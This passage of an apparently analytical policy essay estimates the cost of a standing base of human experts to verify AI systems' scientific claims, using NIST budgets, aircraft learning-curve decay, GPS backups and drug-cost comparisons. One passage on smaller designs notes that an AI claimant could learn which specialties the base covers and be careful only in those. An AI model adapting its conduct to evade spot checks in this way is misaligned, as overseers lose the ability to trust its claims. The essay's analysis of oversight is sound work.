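Most of the money goes to people, so the total depends mainly on how many experts each skill needs, which nobody knows. The trials could be much cheaper. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested Covid treatments in ordinary hospitals, reportedly cost about $500 per patient, and at that rate the liver trial would cost $0.3 million.

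The smaller base would cost more than three times the whole fiscal year 2025 budget of NIST, the US standards institute, and the larger one about 36 times. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives that budget as $1,157 million. Federal News Network's *Federal science agencies facing a 'generational loss,' nonprofit says* (2026) puts research and development spending at US civilian agencies at $73 billion in the same year. The smaller base would cost about 5 percent of that and the larger one 57 percent. The larger base would cost nearly as much as all federally funded medical research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), for which Physics Today lists $48.3 billion. The smaller one would cost slightly more than the research that replaces nuclear tests at the weapons laboratories.

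Judging by NIST's staffing, 50 experts per specialty may be more than a base needs. According to its *Measurement Services Update*, NIST offers more than 450 calibration services and had about 150 calibration staff in 2024, or about one person for every three services. But those staff can get help from the rest of NIST when something goes wrong, and a base has to supply that help itself.

### Why an idle capability is expensive

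Evidence from aircraft manufacturing suggests that closing the base in quiet years to save money, then reopening it when needed, would waste much of what funders had already spent.

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied how much labour Lockheed needed to build its L-1011 TriStar airliners. In the simplest theory of learning, the hours per plane fall as a company builds more planes and never rise again. At Lockheed they rose after the company cut production in the 1970s. Benkard explained this with a stock of experience that grows with each plane and fades over time:

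experience next month = δ × experience this month + planes built this month

The estimate of δ, the share of experience kept from one month to the next, was about 0.96. Over a year that compounds to 0.96¹², or about 0.61, so Lockheed lost almost 40 percent of its experience every year and had to keep building planes to replace it. At that rate, a company that built nothing for five years would keep less than 9 percent. Aircraft makers traditionally assume that doubling their experience cuts the labour for a plane by a fifth. By that rule, the first plane after a five-year pause would take 2.2 times as much labour as the last one before it.

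Laboratory skills may fade more slowly. Lockheed lost experience partly because it laid off workers and moved others to new jobs, whereas a scientist who stays in her field takes much of what she knows with her. But a government that closed the base would also lay people off.

Closing the smaller base for a year would save $3.4 billion on people and instruments. If the 10,000 experts found other work, training replacements for four years at $100,000 a year each would cost $4 billion, and the country would have no independent checks in the meantime. The experts who could teach the replacements might also have left.

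Britain's Astute submarine programme shows how expensive it can be to restart design work after a gap. The yard had lost many of its designers and skilled workers after finishing the previous class, and it eventually brought in engineers from Electric Boat, an American builder. By 2009 the programme was nearly five years late and more than £1 billion over budget, though other mistakes also contributed to the overrun.

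### Why funders tend to cut it

A base would be a public good, meaning that people can use it without paying and without leaving less for others. If American toxicologists find that a solvent limit is wrong, Canada can correct its own limit without paying for the research. Each country therefore has a reason to let another one pay. Fees would not solve the problem. NIST charges for calibrations and has earned an average of $4.8 million a year from them over ten years, which does not cover the cost of maintaining and developing the services.

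The base would also produce few visible results for its cost if the AI systems were usually right. Suppose an AI system makes a disastrous false claim once every 20 years and the base catches half of these claims, or about one every 40 years. The chance of a catch during a politician's four-year term would be 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 10 percent. In the other 90 percent of terms, somebody looking for savings would see thousands of people confirming what everyone already believed.

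Salaries are likely to rise as well. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet still takes as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's day, but orchestras have to raise pay when wages rise elsewhere, or their musicians leave. Experts who aren't allowed to use AI face the same problem. If pay in the rest of the economy rose 5 percent a year for 20 years, the $3 billion payroll would grow to about $8 billion for the same amount of work. AI could instead lower what scientists earn outside the base, which would make them cheaper to hire, but then fewer young people would have a reason to study science.

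Even a widely used laboratory can lose its funding, as NIST's Atomic Spectroscopy Group did. The group measured the exact colours of light that atoms emit and absorb. Engineers use such data to calibrate instruments that must measure colour accurately, such as telescopes and the pulse oximeters that clip onto a patient's finger, according to Michigan Public's *Trump cuts threaten a measurement lab critical for advanced chips and medical devices* (2025). According to *Triumphs, Twilight and Resurgence of the NIST Atomic Spectroscopy Group* (Ralchenko, 2026), written by the group's leader, its online database listed more than 300,000 spectral lines and received nearly a million queries a year, but NIST shut the group down in spring 2025 after about 120 years. Ralchenko attributes the closure to an apparent change in research priorities.

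Physicists petitioned against the closure, and hundreds wrote in support or offered to save the databases. By early summer the University of Maryland and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had taken on all of the group's scientific and engineering staff. The team at Goddard will give priority to the atoms that matter most to astronomers. It had moved one spectrometer by late 2025 and expected a larger machine during 2026, but Ralchenko warned that science might lose the rest of the instruments, some of which stood on specially isolated floors. Ralchenko also wrote that fewer people now have the expertise to judge which published measurements are reliable. A base would need that expertise, and copying the database would not preserve it. Physics Today's *Scientists scramble to save threatened federal research databases* points out that a data set ideally has its own staff to curate it.

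More than 700 people left NIST in 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Only about 80 took the government's offer of several months' pay for resigning. NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million for fiscal year 2026, about $628 million less than Congress had provided for 2024. Congress rejected most of that cut. It gave NIST $1,183.9 million, slightly more than in 2025, not counting projects that members of Congress had added for outside institutions.

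Funding for the laboratories still fell, from $857.2 million in 2025 to $843.9 million in 2026, according to Gates and Szakal. For 2027 the White House requested $729.2 million, and a House bill would provide slightly less. The White House request would raise spending on NIST's centre for testing AI systems from $11 million to $28 million. NIST said it would protect its measurement services despite the overall cut to the laboratories.

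Staff numbers across the US science agencies fell by almost 118,000 between September 2024 and February 2026, Federal News Network reports. Some budgets fared better. Congress gave NIH, for instance, 1 percent more for research in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. A base could therefore keep its funding and still lose the people it was meant to preserve.

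### What happened to navigation without GPS

Governments sometimes keep an old skill or bring it back. In the late 1990s the US Naval Academy began to drop celestial navigation, in which sailors use a sextant to work out their position from the sun and stars, because GPS was much better. It started teaching the subject again in 2015, when officers worried that an enemy could jam satellite signals or hack a ship's computers. The new course took about three hours, which is enough to learn the principle but not to become a good navigator. Even a good navigator can fix a ship's position this way only to within a mile or two. The academy could restart cheaply partly because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject and could help.

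Ground-based radio navigation has had a more mixed history. In 2010 the US Coast Guard switched off Loran-C, a network of transmitters that ships and aircraft had used for decades, to save about $36 million a year. Congress ordered a ground-based backup for GPS timing signals in 2018 but did not provide the money to build it. Britain shut down its own improved version, eLoran, in 2015, then announced in 2025 that it would spend £71 million to bring it back.

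The Federal Aviation Administration is keeping a smaller reserve instead, reducing its network of nearly 900 radio beacons to about 600. That is enough for an aircraft that loses GPS to reach a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles. The smaller network is cheaper, and the remaining beacons stay in good order because pilots use them on ordinary flights.

The need for these reserves was easier to see than the need for a base for checking AI claims would be. Pilots and sailors notice when GPS fails, and jamming in war zones has reminded governments of the danger. If an AI system gave too high a limit for a solvent in drinking water, people might drink the water for years without noticing the error or asking for a backup.

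### The opportunity-cost argument

The money for a base could do a lot of good elsewhere. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) cites an estimate of $2.6 billion to bring one new drug to market, including the cost of failures and of tying up capital. At that price, the smaller base would cost as much as three new drugs every two years, and the larger one as much as 16 a year, roughly a third of the number US regulators approve annually. Other estimates of the cost of a drug are lower, and at those prices the same money would pay for more drugs.

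The base compares even worse with cheaper ways to save lives. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that some malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000. A tenth of the $4 billion a year for the smaller base might therefore save tens of thousands of lives a year. The programmes could not spend the full amount as effectively, because at that price it would save 800,000 lives a year, and malaria kills only about 600,000 people.

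A base would also use laboratories and patients willing to join trials, and money cannot quickly increase the supply of either. Tomašev and colleagues argue that these become the bottleneck as AI makes hypotheses very easy to produce. A patient who helps to repeat an old trial may not be available for a new one. If the argument is right, human checks will displace increasingly valuable research as AI improves.

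People may also die while they wait for a check. Suppose an AI system designs a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year, and a human-run trial delays it by a year. If the claim is false, the drug would kill H people before anyone noticed. When a fraction p of such claims are false, and the trial catches all of them, waiting saves lives on average only if

p × H > (1 − p) × 10,000

H has to be more than 50,000 if one claim in six is false, and more than 990,000 if one in 100 is false. Few drugs could do that much harm unnoticed, so making every AI-designed drug wait for a human check would probably lead to more deaths once the AI was reliable.

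Heidari and Mohseni consider a version of this objection, that insisting on human-led research would lead to more deaths if AI could cure a disease years sooner. The objection is stronger against their position than against a base, which lets AI go on doing research and only adds checks. They give four replies.

They first point out that their framework lets society use verified findings before anyone understands them. They thus accept that a treatment need not wait for an explanation, which removes most of the deaths from delay. But this assumes that somebody has run a trustworthy trial. If the AI system ran it, the agency would still have to decide whether to wait for people to repeat it. The agency could avoid most of the delay by releasing the drug in stages, as with the vaccine, while people ran their own comparison.

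Heidari and Mohseni's second reply is that using things nobody understands also does harm, because people lose the ability to anticipate, contest and correct the consequences. This is a real loss, but they do not say how many deaths would be worth accepting to avoid it, and a patient with liver disease might not accept any.

They also argue that in the extreme case, humanity survives only if it can reconstruct, revise or replace the systems it depends on. This is a good argument for keeping people who can run a water plant or make a vaccine, but a much weaker one for keeping a large staff to repeat experiments. Its strength also depends on how likely the extreme case is, which they do not estimate.

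In their last reply, they allow an exception for emergencies, conceding that speed can matter more than understanding. Researchers who used it would have to say so, and their results would get priority for explanation. The stakes must be exceptional, but it is hard to define what counts as exceptional when cancer kills about ten million people a year.

Heidari and Mohseni admit that these replies do not remove the cost, and hold that their reasons for valuing understanding justify paying it. Their argument supports paying something, but it is equally consistent with a base of $400 million and one of $41 billion.

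The right size depends on how much damage the checks prevent. If the smaller base catches one disastrous claim every 40 years, it will cost $160 billion per catch, so each disaster it prevents must be at least that expensive. For the larger base, the figure is almost $1.7 trillion. Disasters of that size happen: David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid would cost the United States about $16 trillion. But the frequency and the chance of catching such a claim are both invented. Someone who expects a disastrous claim every 400 years will find even the smaller base hard to justify.

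### Smaller designs

A base that covered 20 specialties instead of 200 would cost about $400 million a year. Funders could choose skills that many fields share, such as chemical analysis, cell culture and trial design, along with a few subjects where mistakes would be hard to reverse. But the staff could no longer judge all the AI system's claims from a random sample, and a claimant could learn which 20 specialties they had and be careful only in those. Rival AI systems would cross-check claims in the other fields for much less money, but they might make the same mistakes.

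Ten countries could instead share the full base and pay an average of $400 million each. European countries already divide the cost of the particle physics laboratory CERN according to national income. A country that joined a shared base would give up control of it, and in a war might lose access to the laboratory that tests its water. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that governments may come to treat discoveries as strategic assets and restrict the flow of data across borders. National institutes compare their kilograms with each other, but a single shared laboratory would have no equal to compare itself with. Keeping every specialty in two countries would allow such comparisons but use up much of the saving.

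Practice could also become part of university training. Heidari and Mohseni already want young researchers to work unaided at first, and they note that repeating published work by hand is good training. US universities award roughly 45,000 doctorates in science and engineering a year. If each student spent six months repeating one result without AI, at $60,000 a year, the cost would be about $1.35 billion a year, though some of those months would replace training that students already do. Even if only one repeat in ten were good enough to use, that would give 4,500 a year, more than twice as many as in the illustrative budget.

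Under this design, the people repeating results would have little experience. A student who cannot repeat a result may have made a mistake, and most graduates would lose the skill in jobs where AI does the work. The design also relies on a steady supply of students, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that automation may discourage people from taking advanced degrees. The reserve would then shrink just as the need for it grew. For about $800 million a year, a paid core of 12 experts in each of the 200 specialties could recheck the students' most surprising failures and look after the instruments. With so few in each specialty, one or two resignations in a bad year could leave nobody able to teach the students.
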